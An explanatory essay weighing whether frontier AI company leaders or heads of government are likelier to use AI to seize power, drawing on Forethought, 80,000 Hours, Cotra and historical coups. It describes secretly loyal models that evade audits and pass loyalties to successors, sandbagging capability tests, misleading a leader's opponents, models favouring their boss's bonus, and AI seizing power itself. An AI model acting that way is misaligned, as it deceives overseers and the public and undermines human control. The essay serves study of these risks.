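# Could the leaders of frontier AI companies use AI to seize power?

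## Who leads the frontier AI companies, and what seizing power with AI would mean

AI-enabled power concentration means that a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain large, unchecked power over everyone else. The group might stage a coup, an illegal seizure of control over a state, which even a leader already in office can carry out. Or it might gain power gradually, without any single act that a court would recognise as a crime. Writers on the subject usually focus on heads of government and the leaders of frontier AI companies. A head of government directs a country's executive branch (in the United States, this is the president). Frontier AI companies train AI models at or near the highest level of capability.

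Company executives command no army or police, so it isn't obvious how one could seize power. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, bases much of its case on labour. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who had to find the work at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI systems can do the work instead, a small group could carry out large projects with few human helpers. The group with the best systems could do the most, and the companies that build those systems have access to them first.

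### From training to release

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers train it by feeding it a vast body of text, code and images on thousands of specialised chips, while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the material well. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that training Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released in 2025, cost $480 million. Companies divide decisions about training differently, but typically the chief executive decides how much money and computing power to commit, and the head of research decides which experiments and training runs get them.

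After this stage, a model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of dealing with people. In a second round of training, people and other AI models grade its sample answers, and the algorithm strengthens the tendencies that earn good grades. The aim is to make the model follow the model specification, a document that states how the company intends it to behave and whom it should obey. Researchers and policy staff usually draft the specification, and senior managers approve it. But it affects the model only through the training data and grading, so the people who run this second round can produce a model that departs from the published text.

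That gap matters because it is where someone could make an AI system loyal to a person. A system with a singular loyalty obeys one person or a small group above laws and institutions, and this can be public knowledge. 80,000 Hours gives the example of military AI trained to follow a head of state rather than the law. A system with a secret loyalty serves one person or group while appearing to serve others. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, though these were crude and auditors could find them easily. A model with a more sophisticated secret loyalty might pass it on to later models it helps to build. It is unclear whether outsiders would notice. They could search the training data and test the model in many situations, but only if the company gave them access, and they might need AI nearly as good as the model they were inspecting.

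A company's own staff use a model before the public sees it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff may use an unrestricted version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and may give it permissions that no customer would get. Research leaders largely decide who has access and what the model works on. Its most valuable use is AI research, and if AI becomes good enough at that, it could cause an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research rapidly accelerates AI progress. Stix and colleagues expect this to give companies a reason to keep their best systems internal. Some models might then never be released, and a few people would have exclusive access to the strongest AI capabilities in existence.

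Their 2025 study found that companies appeared to have no governance of internal deployment, and recommended that they set tiers of access and appoint a board to oversee such use. Before a company sells a model, safety teams test it, lawyers and product managers prepare it, and the chief executive or a committee of senior managers approves it. After release, millions of people outside the company can examine how it behaves. A decision about internal use may involve only a handful of people, and outsiders may never learn of it.

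### The companies and the people who lead them

In late 2026, people usually count five American companies as the frontier AI companies. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude and which he founded with other former OpenAI employees. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of Google, which formed its main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, in 2023 under Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk founded and leads xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg founded and leads Meta. In September 2026, all five companies and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement with the White House, promising internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, placed the leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, within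 a few months of one another. China also has strong developers, including Alibaba, DeepSeek (founded by Liang Wenfeng) and Moonshot AI (founded by Yang Zhilin).

Several of these leaders have talked about the danger themselves. Altman named excessive concentration of power and a failure to keep AI under control as the two biggest risks facing AI (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*). Amodei expressed unease at how suddenly and accidentally power had gathered in the industry (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). The worry goes back at least to 2017, when OpenAI's founders exchanged emails about the risk of an "AGI dictatorship" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). These remarks show that the leaders know the argument, but they are poor evidence of intentions, since someone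 who wanted power and someone who feared a rival having it could both make them.

"Leadership" also covers several groups with different powers. A chief executive directs staff, money and computing power from day to day. A controlling founder has enough votes to choose the board, even without a management job. Zuckerberg is both chief executive and controlling founder at Meta. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Google's parent company through shares with extra votes, but neither is its chief executive. A board of directors can normally dismiss the chief executive but does not run training, and most directors would not be able to alter a model themselves. Senior researchers have little formal authority over the company, but they know how to change a model's behaviour and have access to the systems needed to do it.

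To assess who might seize power, it helps to group people by what they can do. "Company leaders" here means the chief executive, the controlling founders and the few senior people who can direct training, computing power and access. Ordinary board directors count as a check on these leaders.

### From lobbying to control of the world

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. The paper sets three conditions for an extreme concentration of power. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, they must use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that only became enormously rich through AI would meet at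 most the first condition.

In the mildest scenarios people discuss, a company uses AI to pursue ordinary politics more effectively. 80,000 Hours imagines a company using AI to lobby each member of Congress with tailored arguments, money and AI help for the next election campaign. Courts, elections and rival companies would still function, and voters could in principle undo the damage.

Further along, institutions survive but stop mattering. Rose Hadshar, the researcher who wrote the profile, described such a future in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Elections continue, and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins. A handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes, and people go along with it because they are getting rich. The written profile includes a similar invented story, in which a company called Apex AI automates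 AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under a council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's software. By 2035 Apex's executives could take over the council outright, but they don't need to, because Apex's systems draft the proposals, assess the options and filter the briefings. Since no coup takes place, it is hard to say when anyone should have stopped them.

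Control of one state by force is a more familiar outcome. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but a coup can succeed with very few people. In 1967, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Plotters win when they keep everyone else from coordinating against them. 80,000 Hours describes several ways AI might take the place of soldiers. A group might have military AI systems that are loyal to it, openly or secretly, or it might hack them. It might also have a much larger supply of skilled AI labour than anyone else, enough to out-plan and out-persuade a government. It could also use that labour to build a secret force of its own, though 80,000 Hours treats this idea as more speculative.

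The leaders of a successful coup would still be far from controlling the world, because no single institution makes all of the important decisions today. A group that captured the United States or China while that country led in AI would be much closer. A company could also seek world control by economic means, but it would start small. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion a year, about 0.6 percent of world output. But the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, and a company with a monopoly on AI that could replace most of that labour might collect a large share of that money. According to the profile, an actor would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade and keep its technology from spreading to outgrow everyone else combined. A company would need to hold a monopoly for a very long time to reach that share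 of output.

Published estimates concern this extreme. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, with routes through company leaders adding up to about 8 percent. These numbers have wide ranges and combine gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feeling. 80,000 Hours similarly defines the problem as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future, and calls the probability very concerning without giving a number. The 8 percent therefore does not measure the chance that an executive comes to dominate one government or buys a legislature. Those are lesser achievements, so they should be more likely if the 8 percent is about right.

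### Means, motive and opportunity

Detectives ask whether a suspect had the means, motive and opportunity. The same questions help in comparing people who have done nothing yet, as long as they are asked about the position as well as the person who holds it.

Means are the resources an attempt to seize power would require. A company leader may have exclusive access to a powerful model, the technical staff to change whom it serves, and a great deal of money. A head of government starts with soldiers, police and legal authority but must get the AI from someone else. Company leaders also differ in their means. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, so Google's leaders can use their company's own capacity, while several of their rivals have to rent it.

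Motive is harder to judge, because it is private and can change. Ambition is the obvious motive, but fear may matter as much. Someone who believes that a rival company or a hostile state is about to take control can come to see taking it first as a duty. For this reason, 80,000 Hours worries that public discussion of the danger could start a scramble for power. It also raises the possibility that someone might take power reluctantly, as the lesser of two evils, and argues that even good intentions may not last once nobody can remove that person.

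Opportunity depends on other people. A leader with means and motive still fails if the board dismisses him, the engineers refuse, or the government finds out in time and sends the police. Stead and Hobbs point out that rulers have had to rely on coalitions of generals and senior officials, and company leaders on coalitions of directors and senior executives, and that loyal AI could do the work of either group. Almost every existing check on a chief executive or a president depends on people who can refuse, so the possibility of replacing them with AI is the strongest reason to doubt that past experience settles the matter.

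### What "likely" assumes

Any estimate of how likely this is depends on two assumptions, and people who seem to disagree about executives often disagree about one of those assumptions instead.

The ways a company's leaders could seize power depend partly on how capable AI becomes. Tailored lobbying needs AI little better than today's. A coup through military AI requires armed forces that have handed much of their work to machines. Overpowering a state by intellect alone requires an intelligence explosion that leaves one company far ahead. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the feedback from using AI to do AI research may be weak, in which case rivals would catch up and no developer would keep a large lead. Expert opinion is a shaky guide to how fast AI will advance. In a survey cited in the 80,000 Hours profile, conducted before the advances of 2025 and 2026, AI researchers gave an even chance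 of full automation by 2047 when asked about tasks, but by 2116 when asked about occupations.

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI reliably do what its controllers intend. If nobody solves it, a would-be dictator has to fear that the AI will turn on him. That may deter him, but if he goes ahead anyway, the AI may end up with the power instead of any human. Cotra describes a scenario in which the AI systems that run the American and Chinese militaries cooperate to disempower both governments. Solving the alignment problem would remove that danger, but it would also make whoever controls the AI far more powerful.

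The estimate by nonplus assumes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century and that alignment is solved. Someone who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that both conditions hold would halve the figures, to about 11 or 12 percent for rule by fewer than 25 people and about 4 percent for the company-leader routes. They would then add something for futures in which AI is weaker or less obedient but still strong enough to help a small group take over.

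## The case that company leaders are among the likeliest to seize power

People who regard company leaders as a serious threat usually argue that if AI becomes able to do the work a coup requires, the people who build it will have it first and will decide whom it obeys. They rarely claim that executives want power more than politicians do. Amodei has made a version of the argument himself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and called it somewhat awkward to say so as the chief executive of one.

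Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give the fullest version of the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They think leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the likeliest people to stage a coup with AI. They are writing about AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. Such AI would outdo the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the danger is greatest if one company is far ahead, but they expect it to remain serious if several stay level.

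Their case has three premises, which concern singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access.

### An AI workforce that obeys one person

A chief executive who wanted to tamper with a model today would have to ask engineers to do it, and any of them could refuse or tell someone. A workforce of AI systems loyal only to the chief executive would remove that obstacle. Forethought imagines a leading company that builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but the managers successfully argue that limits would slow the work down. Nobody in this scenario is plotting anything, but the system would plant a hidden loyalty in the company's next model if a manager asked, because doing so might not break any law.

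A power grab by company leaders is plausible partly because they have ordinary business reasons to want obedient AI. It is also hard to write a rule for when an AI should refuse its boss, because bosses have real authority and most odd-looking orders are innocent.

Some models may even favour a boss without anyone asking them to. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) had eight models advise a fictional company on whether to cut research or marketing spending. A cut would reduce the company's long-term value but raise its short-term income, which could win the chief executive a $250,000 bonus. The researchers told every model to be objective, and varied whom it reported to and whether the bonus was in doubt. When the bonus was in doubt rather than safe, models recommended cuts that were 8.1 percentage points deeper if they reported to the chief executive, and 4.3 points deeper if they reported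 to an outside auditor.

The gap between those two numbers is small and could be chance (p = 0.065), but a follow-up found a similar pattern. The models still reported to the chief executive, and the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's own but 4.2 points when it was a fellow executive's. Only five of the eight models in the main experiment showed a clear effect. The other three, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were all small or older models. Helping a boss get a bonus is also much less serious than helping him carry out a coup, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether models would do the latter. It does show that models can favour their boss without anyone having planned it.

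### Why executives are the likeliest source of a secret loyalty

A foreign spy, a government official or a senior employee might also plant a secret loyalty in an AI model. But Forethought judges an executive at a leading company the likeliest to do it, mainly because an executive would need less human help once AI does most of the research. Planting a loyalty in a prominent model now takes a lot of skilled work, which colleagues would probably notice. A chief executive with sole use of a strong AI researcher could have it do all of that work, with few people left to notice.

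Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, reaches a similar judgement about senior executives and technical leads. They have access to the training systems and to unrestricted models, and they can get around security rules that bind everyone else. He also expects AI to take over their jobs late, so they will still be in place after it has replaced many of the people who might object. But he has similar worries about governments, because he expects several of them to have covert access to the companies by then.

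*AI Integrity* (2026) argues that a sudden jump in capability could expose executives to a temptation that none of their predecessors faced. The paper also warns about junior researchers, who work on the models directly and attract less attention than a chief executive does.

A secret loyalty in a model that never leaves the company could still affect the army, because the model may pass it on to a successor that designs military systems. The army's inspectors would then be looking for a loyalty that someone planted several model generations earlier, before there was a contract to inspect. Auditors easily found the early, crude examples, but black-box tests have since missed hidden loyalties that researchers planted, as Lamerton and Roger found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026).

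Davidson acknowledges, however, that the need for secrecy weakens the case that executives are among the likeliest to seize power. In an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he contrasted a company leader with a president, who could openly demand loyal military AI. The company leader would have to hide the loyalty he built into the model, possibly for years. If anyone kept a copy of the model, a test invented five years later could expose him. His own staff might find the loyalty sooner, since they have better tools than outsiders and can look through the training records. Davidson suspects that for most of an intelligence explosion, an executive's AI would tell him, if he asked about such a plan, that he might well get caught.

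Taking control of an automated army could also be difficult. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to control different weapons, with contractors and military reviewers checking the designs. He doesn't know whether one company's AI could keep hidden control of all of them.

Banerjee, too, thinks defenders have advantages. Loyalties planted in models at different companies are unlikely to match, so the companies' models could check each other. Also, a model could plausibly be serving only a limited number of people, and investigators need to catch each of them only once. The first advantage would shrink if one company pulled far ahead, because its rivals' models might then be too weak to check its models.

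### Exclusive access to the best models

An executive with a large enough advantage in AI may not need secretly loyal AI in military systems to seize power. Forethought expects fewer companies to be able to compete in building the best AI, and fewer people inside each company to have full access to it. It cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027, and adds that AI that improves itself could put one company well ahead of its rivals. Inside each company, Forethought expects managers to withhold dangerous models even from their own staff, and many staff to no longer need those models for their work once AI can do the research.

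A chief executive is well placed to escape a company's restrictions on dangerous AI capabilities. He could demand unmonitored use of the strongest model, arguing that monitoring slows him down or creates legal risk, and he could direct computing power to his own projects. Employees would find it hard to stop him. So a company rule meant to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists can leave them in the hands of one or two people. The paper proposes sharing these capabilities with several independent parties, such as auditors and government bodies, and having more than one party monitor their use.

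Davidson told AXRP that a company leader has an advantage over a president because the company has exclusive access to its AI by default, while a president would have to intervene heavily in its work to get it. Davidson knows of no arms maker that has used its own weapons to stage a coup. But those weapons needed soldiers, whom the state trained and who were committed to the law. Armies also bought from several suppliers, which would have had to conspire. Autonomous weapons designed by one company's AI would remove both obstacles.

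Forethought tells a short story about how a company could seize power. A company automates its own research, replaces its employees and invents years' worth of technology in months. It raises trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make an army of tiny drones, which neutralise key military and government officials and then patrol the capital.

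This executive could seize power without infiltrating the army, but he would need an industrial base that no AI company has today, and the government would see it being built. The authors think a company could quickly convert such factories to weapons production. If so, officials might watch the construction and still recognize the danger too late. The scenario therefore depends on very fast progress in robotics and manufacturing as well as in software.

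### How each factor strengthens the others

A leader who starts with one of these advantages can use it to get the others. An obedient AI workforce can plant secret loyalties in the next generation of models. Exclusive access to the AI systems best at research and hacking makes those loyalties harder for anyone else to find. A secretly loyal AI can create exclusive access by helping the leader fully and deliberately doing worse work for everyone else. It could do badly on tests of its abilities to hide its strength from outsiders, and it could give the leader's opponents bad advice.

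Because of these links, multiplying the three factors' separate probabilities gives too low an estimate of the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor has a 20 percent chance of arising. If they were independent, all three would arise together less than 1 percent of the time. If singular loyalty always arose first and raised the chance of each of the others to 60 percent, the figure would be about 7 percent.

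Defenders can also try to break these links. Forethought recommends that different human teams keep control of different stages of development, even after AI could do all of the work. An executive at such a company would have to recruit accomplices before he could plant anything.

### A lead of a few months

Cotra describes a way for a company to gain great power without anyone plotting to take it. She starts from the idea that people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers' AI can exploit them. Auditors may come to need it against fraud, and police against drones.

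While the leading companies are within a few months of each other, a government can choose among suppliers. But if AI made research ten times as fast during an intelligence explosion, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace. The leading company's systems might then be so much stronger that no rival's AI and no human institution could guard against them, and people might, in Cotra's example, have to rely entirely on Claude to protect themselves from Claude.

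The police and the military would then depend on a single company. If the company had trained its AI to follow the chief executive's orders over those of the normal chain of command, Cotra thinks it would be as though foreign double agents were running the government. If the company instead kept its best AI to itself, it could develop weapons that threatened even the US military. Even an executive who did neither would have a lot of influence, because the government would have to take seriously the wishes of a supplier it could not replace.

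Cotra acknowledges that this argument depends heavily on how abruptly AI progress speeds up. If the acceleration is gentle, a three-month lead might never turn into dependence. The present gap between companies also matters, as does the gap between their internal and public models. One reader, Linch, replied that the government would more likely fully or partly nationalise the companies and take control of their AI's goals. That would stop the company executive but give much of his power to the president.

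Cotra prefers other remedies to keeping several companies level, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and such a balance would be hard to arrange precisely. She would require companies to sell any model that they use internally. She would also require them to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls that make it difficult for the chief executive to secretly train them otherwise. An outside body would need to check compliance with both rules.

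### A fictional chief executive who succeeds

In October 2025 Alex Kastner combined many of these ideas in a story for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. The story follows that scenario's timetable and draws heavily on the Forethought report, so it develops the report's argument but doesn't independently support it.

Kastner states four assumptions:

- Developers solve the alignment problem in time, so the most advanced AI systems have the goals that their makers intended.
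- Checking what goals an AI has remains harder than instilling them, so nobody catches the plot.
- One company and one country have a commanding lead.
- The chief executive of that company is hungry for power and takes it when he sees the chance.

He leaves readers to judge how doubtful the last assumption is, and says that any resemblance to real people is coincidental.

The chief executive of the fictional company OpenBrain starts out with good intentions, hoping that AI will cure cancer and fix the climate. But he expects the government to panic, and perhaps to nationalise his company or misuse its AI for political ends, and he likes being in control. So he makes the AI secretly loyal to himself and puts off deciding what to do with it. The government sets up an oversight committee soon afterwards, too late to prevent this.

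In this scenario, a politician close to the chief executive wins the presidency in 2028 and appoints him as a special adviser. The chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. He ends up like a Japanese shogun, with the president as a powerless emperor, and Chinese diplomats negotiate with him before they meet the president. Congress still sits and people enjoy peace and prosperity, but Kastner warns that a real dictatorship of this kind could go much worse and might even commit genocide.

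He calls this one plausible story among a few that seem about equally likely to him. Members of his team put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2 and 20 percent, if AI itself does not take over. They would go higher if a small group could share the power. These are guesses, and they vary widely for people who work together and presumably share many assumptions. The range includes nonplus's figure of about 8 percent for the routes through company leaders, although that figure assumes solved alignment and superintelligence this century.

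Davidson told AXRP that he would put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly 10 percent, but he was counting coups by a president as well as by company leaders. He thinks it quite likely that company leaders will use AI to increase their influence a little. As an example, he said that Musk had altered the instructions of xAI's Grok to promote political views Musk liked. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed frontier model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

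Davidson is much less sure that an executive would plant a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work if one did. He suggested 40 percent for each of two uncertain steps, which multiply to 16 percent, and treated that as roughly in the same range as 10 percent. He then wondered whether to go higher, since the risks from the company and presidential routes might add together, though he called the number very made up.

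In Kastner's story, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, the AI slightly favours the chief executive on social media and quietly undermines his rivals. Readers of the LessWrong copy questioned whether this would be enough. One commenter doubted that such subtle help could raise anyone's odds of becoming dictator more than tenfold, so someone with a very small chance would still be unlikely to succeed. The commenter also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a pro-Beijing candidate in power by similar means. Kastner replied that the chief executive starts with power and prestige, and that the AI could tailor its influence to each person.

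The commenter eventually agreed that an AI with wildly superhuman political skill would probably succeed. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how good AI will become at politics, and how soon. Davidson expects strategic planning to arrive later than coding or mathematics, because developers can automatically check a program or a proof during training but cannot easily check a political plan. If he is right, a company could have AI systems that were superb researchers for some time before it had one that could put its chief executive in power.

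### Trusting an AI that nobody can check

Kastner points out that his first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, its developers can't know whether they gave it the right ones. The chief executive faces the same problem, because an AI that serves him faithfully would look just like one that exploits him and later turns on him. He might need to be unreasonably confident in its loyalty before letting it act, and Kastner hopes that this will deter some people.

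A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* argued that giving an AI a hidden loyalty to the chief executive makes the problem worse. Such an AI has to evade monitoring and pass its concealed goal to its successors. If it can do that with the chief executive's goal, it can probably do it with any other goal, including its own.

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested to Davidson that the head of an AI company already seems to have a fairly comfortable life. Even if he were 95 percent confident that the AI was loyal, he would be accepting a one in 20 chance of starting a coup that ended with AI in charge.

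Davidson was not convinced. A company might have much better tests than outside auditors, so the auditors could miss a secret loyalty while the company remained confident that the AI had no hidden aims of its own. He also expects people to be able to build secretly loyal AI before any AI could hide its own goals unaided, because a large research effort can achieve far more than a model working things out on the spot. And a company about to release a model anyway would already have accepted some risk that it was misaligned, so making it loyal to the chief executive might not add much to that risk.

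Filan answered that a plotter would also have to spread his AI more widely than he had otherwise planned, which adds to the danger if it is misaligned. Davidson agreed that this offers some hope, because a leader who worried about misalignment might hold back. He said a plotter would want to get his own AI into the military faster, since a coup would be much less certain to work if a rival's AI controlled half of it. But he expected many companies to spread their AI widely regardless.

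Davidson's point about better tests applies less to an executive acting alone, because someone has to design the tests and interpret the results. The chief executive in Kastner's story lacks the technical knowledge to plant the loyalty himself and relies on an AI to do it, so he would have to trust that AI's report that the plan had worked. He could ask a few trusted researchers to check, but they could report him. A small group that included alignment researchers could do some of the checking itself.

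The problem is therefore most likely to deter a cautious executive who would have to act alone. It may not stop one who fears a rival enough to accept bad odds, or one who believes the AI is loyal. Forethought thinks that even if he were wrong about its loyalty, a coup could succeed until the AI systems that carried it out took power for themselves.

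## The case that heads of government are likelier

Presidents and prime ministers may be a greater danger than company leaders, even if AI lets a few people do the work of many and companies have the best AI first. A chief executive who wanted to rule a country would need armed force, legal authority and officials who carried out his orders, and he would have to acquire them under a government that could arrest him. A head of government has all three from the first day in office and would only need to add the AI.

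### Loyal AI in the army and the civil service

Forethought names heads of state, alongside company leaders, as the people most likely to stage a coup. It gives two scenarios that show how little a head of state might have to do. In one, tension with a rival power leads military officials to buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The army is in a hurry, and the suppliers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without clear guidance on which comes first. So the robots will sometimes carry out illegal orders, possibly including one that enables a coup.

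In the other scenario, a popular president deploys AI systems throughout the executive branch. He demands that they prioritize his orders, with only minimal checks that an order is legal. The press protests and some officials resign, but the courts, under pressure from the president, let the automation go ahead. Loyal AI then takes over the officials' jobs.

Unlike Davidson's chief executive, neither leader has to hide what he is doing, and both have a respectable argument for it. Voters chose the president to direct the government, and officials who ignore lawful orders are a problem in a democracy too. In the United States, supporters of the unitary executive theory hold that the Constitution gives the president control of the entire executive branch. Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of presidential power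 and that AI eliminates those constraints. No president can read every file or supervise some two million civil servants, so a lot depends on how those civil servants choose to carry out an order. AI systems could read the files and supervise the civil servants, or replace them.

A leader could also get much closer to seizing power without a coup. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes political leaders, elected or not, who use better surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. Forethought adds censorship and propaganda, and thinks such measures could eventually lead to a coup by the sitting leader. Strikes and civil disobedience might not stop such a leader, because AI could do the strikers' work.

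Some authoritarian leaders already use AI for repression. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls it a crucial tool because it gives them scale, speed and efficiency. The study also argues that AI helps activists to organise and makes it much harder for autocrats to hide corruption. But exposing a corrupt ruler only helps if a court, an electorate or a faction of the army can still act on the information, and AI loyal to the ruler would weaken all three.

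States are also much larger than companies. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. That comparison exaggerates the difference, since a president doesn't control a country's whole economy. But the US federal government alone spends about $7 trillion a year, roughly ten times Walmart's revenue. The government can also search a company, prosecute its managers, break it up or nationalise it. A company can sue, lobby or threaten to move abroad, but it has no legal power to use force against the government.

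Most heads of government lack the AI itself. In a democracy, the president has to buy it or force a company to hand it over, and then find people who can train it to obey him. Linch, in reply to Cotra, predicted nationalisation, which would solve both problems, and also expected the executive branch to control the release of new models. An autocrat may not need a new law to do the same.

### What the estimates in *Paths to extreme power concentration* compare

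In a November 2026 post, nonplus estimates a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, and attributes more than half of that chance to routes that involve a head of government. The post also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so it comes from much the same circle of researchers as the case against executives, though its emphasis differs.

One of the two largest routes, which nonplus labels A1, is for an autocracy to overtake the democracies in AI. Its ruler already governs without effective opposition, so he would not need to stage a coup. His country would only have to win the AI race while he stayed in charge. The other route, D2, is for a democratic head of government to team up with a leading AI company.

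Company leaders account for only about 8 percent, mainly because a company has to get past its own government. Nonplus argues that the government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Few people doubt that the United States could shut down a company today if it decided to, but it is much less certain that the government would recognise the danger early enough.

It is unclear from nonplus's summary whether the 8 percent covers every route in which a company leader takes part, or only those in which company leaders act without a head of government. The second reading fits the explanation better, because a company that has teamed up with the president doesn't have to get past him. If that reading is right, the 8 percent leaves out the joint route and so understates executives' part in the danger. If the joint route accounted for 5 percentage points, to take an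 illustrative figure, company leaders would have a part in 13 of the 23 points, which is more than half, and heads of government could too.

If the 8 percent covers every route in which a company leader takes part, heads of government are likelier by at least 11.5 (half of 23) to 8, or about 1.4 to 1. If it leaves out the joint route, the two may be about equally likely. In the illustration above, company leaders take part in routes totaling 13 points, and heads of government in routes totaling 11.5 to 15. The figures for heads of government also include foreign autocrats, so comparing an American president with an American chief executive requires leaving out A1, and what remains for democratic leaders could be less than 8 points. The estimates therefore give some support to the claim that heads of government in general are likelier to seize power, but they don't settle the comparison within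 the United States.

The estimates are conditional on superintelligence this century and solved alignment. These conditions probably help company leaders, because a company is strongest when it has superintelligence before anyone else. If AI advances more slowly, an executive has fewer ways to overcome a state, while a president still has the army and the police. Heads of government should therefore have a larger advantage over company leaders when the outcome is smaller, such as the capture of one country with AI only somewhat better than today's.

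### Who has seized power in the past

History also suggests that people inside the state are likelier to seize power. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2010, most of them led by soldiers. About half, 227, succeeded.

Leaders already in office make up a smaller but substantial group. A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to take more power or to stay in office. In 1992, for example, President Alberto Fujimori of Peru closed Congress with the army's support. Researchers have counted 148 attempted self-coups between 1946 and early 2021, 38 of them in democracies. Powell and Thyne left these out because they counted only attempts to unseat the sitting leader. Incumbents were behind about a quarter of the attempts in the two counts combined, though this figure is rough because the periods differ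 slightly.

Milan Svolik, another political scientist, studied how dictators fall. He could establish what happened to 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Government insiders, including soldiers, removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 11 percent, and foreign intervention 5 percent.

Coup counts understate how often elected leaders seize power, because many who do so dismantle democracy through steps that are individually legal. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt argue in *How Democracies Die* (2018) that elected governments, rather than generals, have caused most democratic breakdowns since the end of the Cold War. These cases are probably the most relevant part of the record for rich democracies, where soldiers almost never attempt coups.

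These counts leave out any attempt by a company acting alone, because Powell and Thyne defined a coup attempt as the work of the military or other elites within the state. Businessmen have, however, overthrown governments. In 1893 a group made up largely of businessmen and lawyers deposed the queen of Hawaii while American marines stood by in the capital. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana merchant, financed mercenaries who helped a former president of Honduras back to power, and he received generous concessions in return.

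Both targets were small states. In Hawaii the plotters relied on the forces of a much larger state, and in Honduras Zemurray put a local politician in office instead of governing himself. No company has overthrown the government of a great power in which it was based. But companies have never had a product that could replace soldiers and officials, so history is better evidence of the obstacles a company faces than of whether AI would remove them.

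### A company with its own army

The East India Company went further than any of these. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly on English trade with Asia. In 1757 its forces defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, after the Company had conspired with one of his commanders. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and the neighbouring provinces. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000, most of them Indian soldiers, and it controlled much of India.

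The East India Company shows that a company can govern millions of people by force, but it had advantages that no AI company has today. Its charters from the Crown gave it the right to wage war and make peace in Asia. It operated several months' voyage from London, so its officers could fight a war before Parliament heard of it. The Mughal empire was breaking up, and local rulers and bankers were willing to help the Company against their rivals. Once it controlled Bengal, it could pay for soldiers with taxes. An AI company has its headquarters and many of its data centres within easy reach of the police, and it would break the law as soon as it began to raise an army.

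The Company also never overpowered the British state. In 1773 it needed a government loan, and Parliament passed a law to regulate it. Parliament put the Company's political affairs under a government board in 1784 and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after many of its Indian soldiers had rebelled. People who think governments will defeat ambitious companies can cite this history.

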